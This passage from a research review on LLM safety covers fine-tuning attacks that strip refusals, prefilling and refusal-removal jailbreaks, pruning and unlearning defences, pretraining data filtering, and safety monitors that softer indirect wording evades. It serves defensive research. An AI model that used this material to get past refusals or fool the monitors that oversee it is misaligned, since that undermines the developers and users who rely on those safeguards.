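Other training methods affect more of the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training reduced the probability of each token in 200 unsafe replies. Across three models, a staged version of DPO produced about three times the total reduction of standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, where shallow training has little effect, it raised the average reduction from 3.3 to 9.0. The staged models were also more resistant to attacks on the opening of the reply.

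*ShallowDefend* (2026) changes the format of the reply instead. The model first writes an assessment of the conversation, then a token that states its decision, then its answer. Safety training has its largest effect around the decision token, so the early tokens still determine the outcome, but the model writes its assessment before them. By overwriting the decision, the researchers could make the reply either safer or less safe, which is good evidence that the written decision controls the answer.

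Safety-trained models may also have an unused ability to reassess a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the formatting tokens that normally open a model's turn into the middle of harmful replies. Activations at these tokens separated harmful replies from harmless ones far more clearly than activations at the last generated word, and the separation improved as the reply grew longer. The formatting tokens may work better because safety training has taught the model to choose between answering and refusing when it reaches them.

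### When fine-tuning removes the refusal

Qi and colleagues also proposed a training loss that protects the predictions for the first few tokens when someone later fine-tunes the model. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Llama-2-7B with fine-tuning data that was 10% harmful. On AdvBench, harmful replies fell from 17.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 12.1% with the new loss. But when the harmful data came from a different source, the protected model gave harmful replies to 86.4% of the requests and the unprotected one to 84.8%. Two defences that prepare a model before fine-tuning delayed the damage, but harmful replies kept rising as training went on.

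The harm reading usually survives such damage, as earlier fine-tuning experiments suggested. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one that studied GPT-2) fine-tuned six chat models on harmful examples. After 100 examples, the models refused almost nothing. A probe trained before fine-tuning still separated harmful from harmless prompts afterwards, with AUROCs of 0.750 to 0.995. It beat a classifier that only counted words in 67 of 72 cases.

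But the probe's original threshold often failed. In 49 of the 72 cases, its accuracy was 60% or lower because fine-tuning had shifted all the scores in the same direction while largely keeping their order. Later layers may have a similar problem if they respond only when the harm signal exceeds a fixed level. The information would still be there, but at values that no longer trigger a refusal. The experiment does not test this, so the loss of refusals does not necessarily mean that fine-tuning cut the connection between harm and refusal.

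Three base models behind some of these chat models reached AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944 on the same prompts, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat versions. The ability that survives fine-tuning was therefore mostly present before safety training, as expected if post-training mainly teaches models how to respond.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and general reasoning. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. After fine-tuning, probes for harm still had an accuracy of 0.98, but probes trained to predict whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

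Zhu and colleagues call this a failure of decision rather than perception. But both models fulfilled only a minority of the harmful requests, so they had not stopped responding to harm. The training examples contained long reasoning before each answer, so the models may instead have started deciding how to respond during that reasoning, leaving less for a probe to find beforehand. The effect was also uncommon. It did not appear in two runs with a 14B Qwen model, in Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B, or when the researchers trained the 3B Qwen model on a different mathematics dataset.

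### Which layers should a developer protect?

If particular layers produce refusals, a developer could protect those layers during fine-tuning. *Surgery* (2026) reviews several attempts to find them and concludes that they largely agree on early and middle layers, but other studies disagree. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) finds that the features of safe and unsafe examples separate best well past the midpoint. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) picks out one layer in Llama 3 by scaling layers one at a time and measuring how the number of refusals changes. It started its search at layer 11, on the grounds that earlier layers lack awareness of safety, so it could not have found an earlier one.

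| How researchers chose the layers | Model | Layers | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are crucial for telling malicious requests apart, reviewed in *Surgery* | Llama-3-8B | 6–12 of 32 | 19–38% |
| Scaling the layer changes refusals most, in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* | Llama 3 | 13 of 32 | 41% |
| Fine-tuning changes them more on harmful than on harmless requests, in Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 15–19 of 28 | 54–68% |
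| Same method, in Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 20–26 of 36 | 56–72% |
| Features separate safe from unsafe examples, in *Interpretable Safety Alignment* | A 26-layer model | 15–23 of 26 | 58–88% |

The methods measure different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. Harm may be easy to read in one layer, while changes to a different layer affect refusals and fine-tuning damages yet another. Results also vary between models. In their *Panacea* experiments, Wang and colleagues searched for the change to a fine-tuned model's weights that would most increase its loss on harmful answers. The largest changes fell in the early layers of Llama-2-7B, in the middle and final layers of Gemma-2-9B, and in the final layers of Qwen2-7B. *SLDR* (2026) adds that earlier methods often ignored whether a layer promotes or opposes refusal. Strengthening a layer can make refusals more common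 or rarer, depending on the layer, so a layer can be important for refusal because it makes refusals less likely.

The 2026 study by Lee and colleagues tested whether protecting such layers works. They ran the original model and the damaged one on the same text and copied the original's full residual stream into the damaged model after one layer, for the prompt and every generated token. Copying after an early layer restored few refusals, but refusals returned abruptly past a certain depth. That depth was between half and about four fifths of the way through the network. They then took fresh copies of the six original models, froze all the layers up to that depth, and repeated the fine-tuning on the remaining layers.

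Freezing layers did not protect any of the six models against fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% to 96% of harmful requests before the attack and at most 1% afterwards, whether or not 18 of its 32 layers were frozen. The choice of layers did not seem to be the problem, because refusals still fell to between 0% and 19% in four other models when the researchers froze the layers that earlier work had recommended for them.

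The toy network shows how this can happen. Suppose that layers 1 to 5 are frozen, so the harmful request still reaches layer 6 as (4, 2). Training can make layer 6 subtract 5 after doubling the refusal value, which gives −1, and the network answers. The frozen layers still detect the harm and produce a refusal signal, but the last layer overrides it. When the lower layers of Llama were frozen, copying restored refusals at layers 27 and 28 instead of layer 15, as would be expected if fine-tuning had created the override in the layers that remained free. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar shift when they penalised movement along a safety direction in selected layers. Movement then appeared in layers they had not penalised, so they had to extend the penalty to those layers. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) reports, citing earlier research, that freezing individual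 safety-critical neurons does not generally stop such attacks either.

Freezing did change the kind of reply. Across the six models, the share of replies that were not refusals but that a safety classifier still rated safe rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these replies contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. The frozen layers may still have influenced the response after the model stopped refusing, an effect that counting only refusals would have missed.

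Freezing layers worked better against small amounts of harmful data. In Llama, it kept refusals near their original level after 10 harmful examples but not after 25. When 5% of a set of 100 training examples was harmful, the protected model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests and learned its intended task. At 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing layers could therefore protect a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but not stop an attacker, who can add more.

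## Where should a model be edited to make it safer?

If recognising harm and responding to it are separate, a developer could try at least four kinds of edit to make a model safer. Three of them change terms in the rough routing formula, $f = \sum_c w_c h_c + g$. They erase the harm readings $h_c$, strengthen the weights $w_c$ that connect those readings to refusal, or raise $g$, which makes refusal more likely for every request. The fourth leaves refusal alone and impairs the model's ability to write harmful answers. The table shows what each edit should do if the separation is real.

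| Edit | Recognition of harm | Refusals | Reply if a jailbreak suppresses refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the harm reading | lost | fewer | harmful |
| Strengthen the link from harm to refusal | kept | more, for harmful requests | harmful |
| Strengthen refusal in general | kept | more, for all requests | harmful |
| Impair harmful answers | kept | unchanged | useless to an attacker |

Erasing a model's ability to recognize harm would leave it no basis for refusing harmful requests, and it could not moderate other people's text either. HARC is meant to strengthen the link between recognition and refusal by training the model's harm and refusal signals to rise together. Only an edit that impairs the harmful answers themselves should still protect a model once an attacker has got past its refusals.

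### Removing the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, impaired harmful answers in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models by setting a tiny share of their weights to zero. To find these weights, they removed refusal from a copy of each model and collected its answers to 412 harmful requests from AdvBench. They then scored every weight $W$ in the original model on each request and answer $x$:

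$$I(W, x) = W \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request}).$$

Setting $W$ to zero changes the loss by about $-I$. If $W$ is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2, the score $I$ is −0.1. Removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less likely. Weights with negative scores therefore support harmful answers. The sign is essential because weights with positive scores suppress harmful answers, so removing them makes a model more harmful.

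Some weights that support harmful answers also support ordinary ones. The researchers therefore scored the weights again on 412 harmless instructions, this time ignoring the sign, and subtracted one set from the other:

$$S = S_{\text{harmful}}(q) \setminus S_{\text{harmless}}(p).$$

Here $S_{\text{harmful}}(q)$ contains the fraction $q$ of weights with the most negative scores on harmful answers, and $S_{\text{harmless}}(p)$ contains the fraction $p$ that matter most for harmless answers. For Llama, $q$ was 0.004% and $p$ was 0.07%. After the subtraction, the researchers removed roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters, or at most about one weight in 100,000.

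Two controls suggest that the choice of weights matters. Removing random weights of similar size from the same components changed neither harmful answers nor general abilities, and removing the next-ranked weights reduced harm less. The method can't isolate every ability, however. When Orgad and colleagues used it to remove factual knowledge, the models also became less able to write harmful answers.

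### What the pruned models could still do

The next table compares two models before and after pruning. Harmfulness is a classifier's score from 0 to 1 for how willing and useful a reply is. In the rows marked "prefilled", the researchers wrote the first words of the reply, which usually prevents a refusal.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B: before, after | Qwen2.5-14B: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (prefilled) | 0.55, 0.04 | 0.17, 0.00 |
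| Harmful requests refused | 85%, 99% | 100%, 100% |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful (prefilled) | 99%, 100% | 99%, 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmless (prefilled) | 98%, 68% | 100%, 88% |
| Quality of explanations of harm, from 1 to 5 (prefilled) | 4.6, 4.2 | 5.0, 3.9 |
| Requests to explain harm refused | 50%, 100% | 1%, 99% |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68%, 64% | 69%, 65% |

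The pruned models lost most of their ability to write harmful answers but could still recognise and explain harm, as the separation predicts. A moderator needs these remaining abilities, but pruning made them hard to use, because the models showed them reliably only with a prefilled reply. Without one, they refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful, and Qwen also refused 91% of questions that asked only whether a request was harmful. Llama labelled about a third of harmless requests as harmful.

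Pruning was less effective against the strongest attack, which combined prefilling with the removal of refusal. On a benchmark not used to choose which weights to prune, pruning lowered Llama's harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.35. The pruned Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.13 and the pruned Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.46. Many of the pruned models' replies under this attack were incoherent, including long repetitions of a single letter.

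Results for other jailbreaks were mixed. An optimised string of characters raised Llama's harmfulness score to 0.281 before pruning but only to 0.002 afterwards. Another attack fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which the model complies with harmful requests. With 256 such exchanges, pruning lowered the score from 0.286 to 0.021 in Qwen2.5-14B, but only from 0.425 to 0.239 in Llama. With 16 exchanges, it did not lower Llama's score.

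The main side effect was over-refusal. Orgad and colleagues asked the models for harmless financial advice, a subject close to fraud and insider trading, which models learn to refuse. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. Qwen2.5-14B still answered most of the questions but opened 73.0% of its replies with an apology. The researchers infer that some of the removed weights normally suppress refusal, so the edit also strengthened it. Stronger refusal can't explain the drop in harmful answers when refusal had been removed, however.

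Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely, but not completely, restored harmful answers, so pruning had not erased the underlying knowledge. Asked for a tool that writes fake business reviews, the unpruned Llama gave a full specification after fine-tuning, while the pruned one gave a single sentence describing such a tool. The harmfulness classifier still scored these replies at 0.95 and 0.81, respectively. A language model used to rate how much each reply would help a malicious user gave low scores to the pruned models more often than to the unpruned ones.

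### Pruning recognition and refusal instead

The researchers used related methods to try to remove other abilities. In Llama, they could not remove the ability to label requests as harmful without also making its trivia answers worse and its text less coherent. This is some evidence that erasing a model's ability to recognize harm would also damage its other abilities.

In Qwen2.5-14B, the same edit probably removed the model's tendency to answer "yes" when asked whether a request was harmful, but not its ability to recognize harm. The edited model always answered "no" to that question, yet it still refused 81% of harmful requests and explained the harm well when prefilled, with a score of 4.5. The result therefore probably doesn't contradict the prediction that a model needs to recognize harm in order to refuse.

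Removing refusal left the models able to write harmful answers, as expected, but it also made their explanations of harm worse. After the more aggressive of two such edits, Qwen explained that a request to pirate software was harmful because "pirate software" might mean games about pirates. Although the weights that the researchers identified for generating, refusing, explaining and detecting harm hardly overlapped, removing one set can damage an ability associated with another.

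### One set of weights for many harms

Orgad and colleagues also selected weights using only one kind of harm and tested the pruned models on another. They excluded requests that involved both. For example, when they used malware to find the weights and privacy violations to test the models, they left out requests for malware that steals personal data. Removing the weights for malware also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Transfer was similarly strong between almost all pairs of categories. Different kinds of harmful answers therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights, much as the harm directions for different categories share a large common part.

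This machinery became easier to separate from general abilities during training. The researchers pruned OLMo-3-7B after each training stage and recorded how much this could reduce harmfulness without lowering trivia accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. They prefilled all replies. They did not test removing refusal from the early versions, which had not yet been post-trained.

| Version of OLMo-3-7B | Reduction with refusal intact | Reduction with refusal removed |
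|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 47.1% | not tested |
| After further pretraining | 54.7% | not tested |
| After training on long texts | 77.6% | not tested |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| After DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning achieved a much smaller reduction once refusal was removed, so it had worked mostly by making the model refuse more. From DPO onwards, pruning impaired the harmful answers themselves. The 10-point limit is generous for a model that answered only 43% to 45% of the trivia questions correctly at these stages. With a 5-point limit and refusal removed, the reduction was 38.5% after supervised fine-tuning, 83.1% after DPO and 72.8% after reinforcement learning. The jump at DPO is still there, but reinforcement learning no longer improves on it.

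Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety training concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in fewer, more separable weights. Their comparison can't establish that DPO itself causes this, since each version also had more training than the one before. Results from Mistral-7B-Instruct, which learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, are consistent with their account. With refusal removed and a limit of 5 points, pruning lowered that model's harmfulness by only 12.2%. Model size matters too, since pruning could not separate harmful answers from general abilities in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

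### Is refusal easier to locate?

The researchers looked for the shortest run of layers in which pruning had as much effect as pruning the whole model. For refusal, five to seven layers were enough: 11 to 15 of 32 in Llama, 24 to 29 of 48 in Qwen2.5-14B, and 40 to 46 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B, counting from 0. These layers lie between about a third and three quarters of the way through each model, broadly where other experiments place the step from recognition to refusal.

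Harmful answers could not be traced to a few layers. In Llama, it took a run of 16 layers to match the full effect, and no run of eight layers within those 16 did much. In the Qwen models, even half the layers were not enough. If this is right, a developer or an attacker can target refusal in a few layers, but an edit to prevent harmful answers has to reach most of the network.

The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the two searches used interventions of very different sizes. For refusal, the researchers used an older method that removes about 2,600 times as many weights as their own. Applying that method to only five layers is still a large edit, while removing a quarter of the tiny set of weights behind harmful answers may be too small a change to have a noticeable effect.

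### Where a model computes something and where to change it

In a network that adds its updates together, editing the layer that computes a behaviour may not be the only way to change it. In the toy network, layer 5 turns harm into refusal. A developer who wanted more refusals could edit that layer, make layer 2 write a larger harm value, or make layer 6 add a constant to the refusal value.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, a 28-layer model, using causal tracing, which measures where a model holds a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the landmark's name reduced this to 0.001. They then restored the original activations a few layers at a time. The layers that brought back most of the probability presumably hold the fact.

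Researchers traced 652 facts to layers of a model, then overwrote each fact with a false one by changing a single MLP matrix. Edits did not generally work better in layers with stronger tracing effects. At layer 6, a common choice for such edits, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

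Edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible change at every tested layer except the last. Much of the 94.7% may therefore come from edits failing at that one layer. Still, their success at the other layers strengthens the point that a fact does not have to be edited where tracing finds it.

The finding holds more strongly for some models than for others. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing in LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in masked words in any order. Across layers, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well in many layers that tracing ranked low.

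### Does knowing the location help a model forget?

Removing knowledge so that nobody can recover it, called unlearning, is harder than overwriting one answer, and the location of the edit may matter more for it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguished the MLPs that look up a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, from the later components that turn it into an answer. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, it compared edits to the lookup MLPs with edits to components chosen by their effect on the output. Edits to the lookup MLPs held up better when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions or retrained the model on half of the altered facts. Edits to the components chosen by output often did no better than training the whole model. An edit that changes only the last step leaves the knowledge in place for other prompts to reach. Safety training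 that changes only the refusal has the same weakness.

All such studies are difficult because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They taught two models about invented authors while allowing only a random 10% of the MLPs' value vectors to change. Then they tried to remove that knowledge by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%. Changing the same vectors gave no detectable advantage with any of four unlearning methods. With one method in Llama-3.1-8B, a score combining forgetting and retention of other knowledge was 0.593 for the same vectors and 0.586 for the different ones.

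A similar experiment a year later reached a different conclusion. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) stored personal details of invented people in known weights of two OLMo models, then tested several unlearning methods. They used AUROC to measure whether each method changed the weights holding the information more than other weights. The best existing method scored 0.515, barely better than guessing. A simple method that was given the location of those weights scored 0.915. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on other people's details and tested them again, the simple method leaked the fewest email addresses, but the best existing method protected phone and driving licence numbers equally well.

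The two results are partly compatible, because the studies measured different things. Lee, Hwang and colleagues measured how well a model forgot without losing other knowledge, while Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the information came back. Changing the wrong weights might hide a fact as well as changing the right ones, but leave it easier to recover. However, Boglioni and colleagues compared their informed method with different methods and did not try the same method on the wrong weights, so part of its advantage may come from something other than the choice of weights.

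Research on real models doesn't point to one best depth either. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) reports that changing one or two layers of Llama-3.1-8B barely reduced toxic text, while changing three or more worked better on average, especially in the middle and later layers. *TULIP* (2026) chose the layer separately for each input, which improved every existing unlearning method it tested, though each result came from a single run. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained corrections to AI agents' mistakes into either a causally important band of layers or all layers. Training only the band worked better in some cases and worse in others, and no low-compute measurement predicted which.

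The structure of the model may matter more than the choice of layer. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) found that, with the same data and the same three unlearning methods, models lost less of their other knowledge when they represented the unwanted knowledge more separately. The OLMo-3 results would fit this, since pruning did less collateral damage once training had made harmful answers more separable.

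### Edits and needless refusals

An edit that raises refusal in general should also make a model refuse more harmless requests. *OPIUM* (2026) found this when steering Qwen2.5-7B by adding a refusal direction to its middle layers. Harmful compliance fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but full answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. The paper's own method optimises for both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It raised full answers to 61.3%, above the original model's level, but lost most of the safety gain, with harmful compliance at 27.5%. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised full answers only slightly over ordinary steering, from 39.0% to 41.0%.

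Editing selected components can give a better balance than steering. *Steer2Edit* (2026) turns a steering direction into changes to the weights of individual components. The results below are for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is unusually cautious.

| Version | Safety score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.9% | 60.1% |
| Moderate steering | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Strong steering | 80.1% | 76.0% |
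| Edited weights | 88.1% | 66.4% |

The edited model was safer than the strongly steered one and refused fewer harmless requests, so the edit came closer to strengthening the link from harm to refusal than to raising refusal across the board. Still, the unedited model already refused harmless requests at a high rate, and the edit raised that rate by about six percentage points.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026) also aims for selective refusal, by changing only weights in a sparse circuit that matters for it. The paper attributes its better selectivity to the choice of weights, whereas in the unlearning experiment, editing the true location gave no advantage. But the tasks differ, because selective refusal requires a change whose effect depends on the type of request, while forgetting a fact only requires the model to stop producing it.

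Edits also need to be checked for side effects other than needless refusals. Some late edits to Sarvam-30B damaged ordinary text, and removing a political direction from Qwen3-8B led the model to make up facts. A count of refusals would miss this damage.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

The edits to refusal don't remove what a model knows, so a little fine-tuning can undo them. For dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, developers can instead filter the relevant documents out of the pretraining data. An attacker who disables refusal entirely then still can't get that knowledge from the model.

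*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological threats. The filtered models kept their general abilities and resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps, whereas 30 examples largely restored harmful answers in the models Orgad and colleagues pruned. The studies measured different things, but a large gap makes sense. A few examples can teach a model to use knowledge it already has, but they can't supply thousands of missing facts. *Deep Ignorance* also found that filtering complements the Circuit Breakers defence.

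Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make relearning harder still, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered it out of the pretraining data and, between ordinary training steps, trained the model to get worse at predicting medical text. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone.

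Filtering also works outside language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters became worse at modelling viral proteins but not other proteins, and the effect tended to be greater in larger models.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes filtering individual tokens from training data rather than whole documents, because dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents and removing those documents discards useful text. The paper also notes that most leading AI companies already use some basic filtering.

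Filtering suits harms that depend on specialised knowledge. A threatening message or a racist joke requires no rare facts, so a model trained on filtered data could still write one, and developers would still have to rely on how it responds to the request. Combining several changes to the training data may help with such harms. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) found that models trained on a combination of filtered text, rephrased text, safety tags and example refusals withstood the removal of a refusal direction better than models trained with refusals alone.

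Filtering pretraining data could also weaken a model's ability to recognize harmful requests. If that ability comes largely from pretraining, a model trained on no text about dangerous pathogens may be worse at detecting when a user asks about one. It could then fail to refuse if the user supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt.

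## Can a monitor catch what the model recognises but does not refuse?

Instead of changing a model, a developer can add a monitor, a classifier that flags dangerous requests or answers so that the surrounding software can block them. Models sometimes recognise a request as harmful and answer it anyway, so a monitor that reads their activations might catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. It would need little extra computation, because the model already computes the activations, and it could flag a request before the model starts to answer. This works only if the monitor's harm score stays high when the model fails to refuse a harmful request and stays low for harmless requests that look similar.

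### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues proposed such a monitor, Latent Guard, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. It relies on their finding that activations at the last instruction token group by harmfulness. The only preparation is to average the activations of 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered, separately at each layer. For a new request $p$, the score is

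$$\mathrm{LG}(p) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\left[\cos\!\left(x_\ell(p), \mu_\ell^{+}\right) - \cos\!\left(x_\ell(p), \mu_\ell^{-}\right)\right],$$

where $\mu_\ell^{+}$ and $\mu_\ell^{-}$ are the harmful and harmless averages after layer $\ell$. If the cosines average 0.71 with the harmful requests and 0.68 with the harmless ones, the score is 0.03. Latent Guard flags every request that scores zero or higher, and the software could then cut off the reply.

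In the original results, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time in Qwen2 on persuasive prompts, which wrap a harmful request in a legitimate-sounding argument. Llama Guard 3, a text classifier that Meta trained to detect unsafe requests, was right 17.8% of the time. Zhao and colleagues reported that Latent Guard matched or beat Llama Guard 3 across several kinds of jailbreak.

The persuasive prompts in this test were all harmful, however, so a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The comparison also depends on each monitor's threshold. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 flagged only 11% of persuasive requests whose plain versions it had flagged. Yet it ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost as well as before, with AUROC falling by at most 0.03. Its low score on persuasive prompts may reflect a strict threshold more than an inability to detect the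 harm. A fair comparison needs thresholds that give every monitor the same false-alarm rate.

### The same request, asked more softly

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, made such a comparison and also asked which harmful requests the monitors caught. A monitor adds little protection when it flags a request the model would refuse anyway, so it matters most on the harmful requests the model answers.

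The study used 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks, each in a blunt, a direct and an indirect version. Language models wrote the missing versions, and two models, including the one that wrote most of them, checked that the intent had not changed. In the example given to the writing model, the blunt version demands a plan to rob an old lady and get away with it. The direct version asks how to take money from an elderly woman without her noticing, and the indirect version asks how a character in a story might quietly take advantage of an elderly neighbour.

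Karne sampled Gemma-4-31B, a Google chat model, eight times on each version and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

The indirect requests appear to ask for the same thing as the blunter versions, rather than something milder that the model may be right to answer. Two human annotators judged that all three versions asked for the same thing in 97% and 100% of a sample of 100. Karne also graded the answers against the original request. Of the 344 requests that the model refused when they were blunt but answered in a softer version, two automated graders agreed that 297 had received at least one harmful answer. Human annotators rated nearly all of a sample of these answers harmful. The annotators often disagreed with the intended order of the direct and blunt versions, so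 the contrast between indirect requests and the other two is more reliable.

Karne then tested four text classifiers, two probes on Gemma's activations and a version of Latent Guard, setting each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real users. The table gives the results for the indirect requests.

| Monitor | AUROC | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught |
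|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard (text) | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (text) | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

The monitors that read activations caught two thirds or more of the requests that Gemma refused but less than a quarter of those it answered. Their AUROCs are still fairly high, because a request that scores higher than 90% of ordinary prompts counts towards a high AUROC, even though a monitor allowed to flag only 1% of ordinary prompts would miss it.

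The answered requests in the table may have been milder than the refused ones, which could explain both why the model answered them and why the monitors missed them. Karne checked this for the text classifiers by splitting the requests into eight categories of harm. On average, the classifiers caught refused requests more often than answered ones in every category. Severity could still vary within a category, but it can't explain why the same request goes undetected when someone words it more softly.

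The harm reading shows why the activation monitors failed. Karne measured the reading at the last instruction token, in units of its standard deviation across harmless prompts.

| Wording | Requests the model answered | Requests the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Direct | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Blunt | 1.5 | 4.9 |

Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1, above the average harm reading for answered requests and below the average for refused ones. For the 344 requests that the model answered only in softer wording, the harm reading fell by 3.8 standard deviations between the blunt version and the softest one it answered, and the refusal signal fell too. Because the harm reading had mostly faded, these were not cases where the model clearly recognised the harm but failed to refuse, which are the cases people hope activation monitors will catch.

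The model's internal signal of harm was still present when it answered indirect requests. A monitor with a threshold that flags 10% of harmless prompts would catch half of the indirect requests that the model answered and 86% of the requests it refused, but few services could accept that false alarm rate.

Combining monitors helped little, because they tended to miss the same requests. When Karne held the combined false-alarm rate at 1%, flagging a request if either monitor in a pair flagged it never beat the best single monitor. Averaging two monitors' scores beat it for only one pair out of 21.

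### Training a guard to look past wording

Text classifiers that never see Gemma's activations missed many of the same requests, so the wording must be part of the problem. Karne tested this inside Qwen3Guard, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, by computing the average change in its activations from indirect to blunt wording. Adding this change to Qwen3Guard's activations on indirect requests that Gemma had answered raised the share it flagged from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect.

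The same shift computed from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. With the guard's harm direction removed from the original shift, the share was still 85%. The guard apparently treats blunt wording itself as evidence of harm, although harm information could remain in directions that Karne did not remove.

Karne next fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Each version again had a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The table shows how the results depended on the training data. "Alarming words" is the harmless half of XSTest, and the last column is the average share caught on 24 other sets of harmful prompts.

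| Training data | Answered indirect requests caught | False alarms, indirect wording | False alarms, alarming words | Other harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Same, plus harmless requests that sound harmful | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
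| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |

When the only indirectly worded requests in training were harmful, the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, and its false alarms on such wording rose to 16.1%. Adding harmless requests that sound harmful, which are often indirect too, taught it to treat indirect wording as a sign of harmlessness, and it then missed nearly all harmful requests. When training included both harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, the guard caught 89% of the harmful requests that Gemma answered and raised few false alarms on indirect wording.

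The remaining problem was false alarms on words such as "kill". Adding harmless requests that contain alarming words, along with a penalty for changing the guard's scores on harmless text, roughly halved the false alarm rate, to 4.8%. The guard still caught 88% of the answered requests.

A classifier can evidently infer the intent of most indirect requests from their text if its training makes wording useless as a cue. Karne did not train any activation monitor this way. A probe might improve as much from such training, but only if the protected model represents the intent behind an indirect request in a form the probe can read.

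### Judging the request or predicting the refusal

An activation monitor can miss the same harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, either because the same wording misleads it or because it detects a signal that the model will refuse, which is weak whenever the model is about to answer. Mishra and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations in 15 chat models with up to 32 billion parameters. They tested 38 monitors that varied in method (such as Latent Guard or linear probes), training set, and token position (the last instruction token or the last template token).

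Their test compares two models, A and B, on prompts that one refuses and the other answers. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which A's monitor separates the prompts in this set that A refused from those it answered, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B. The disagreement statistic is

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

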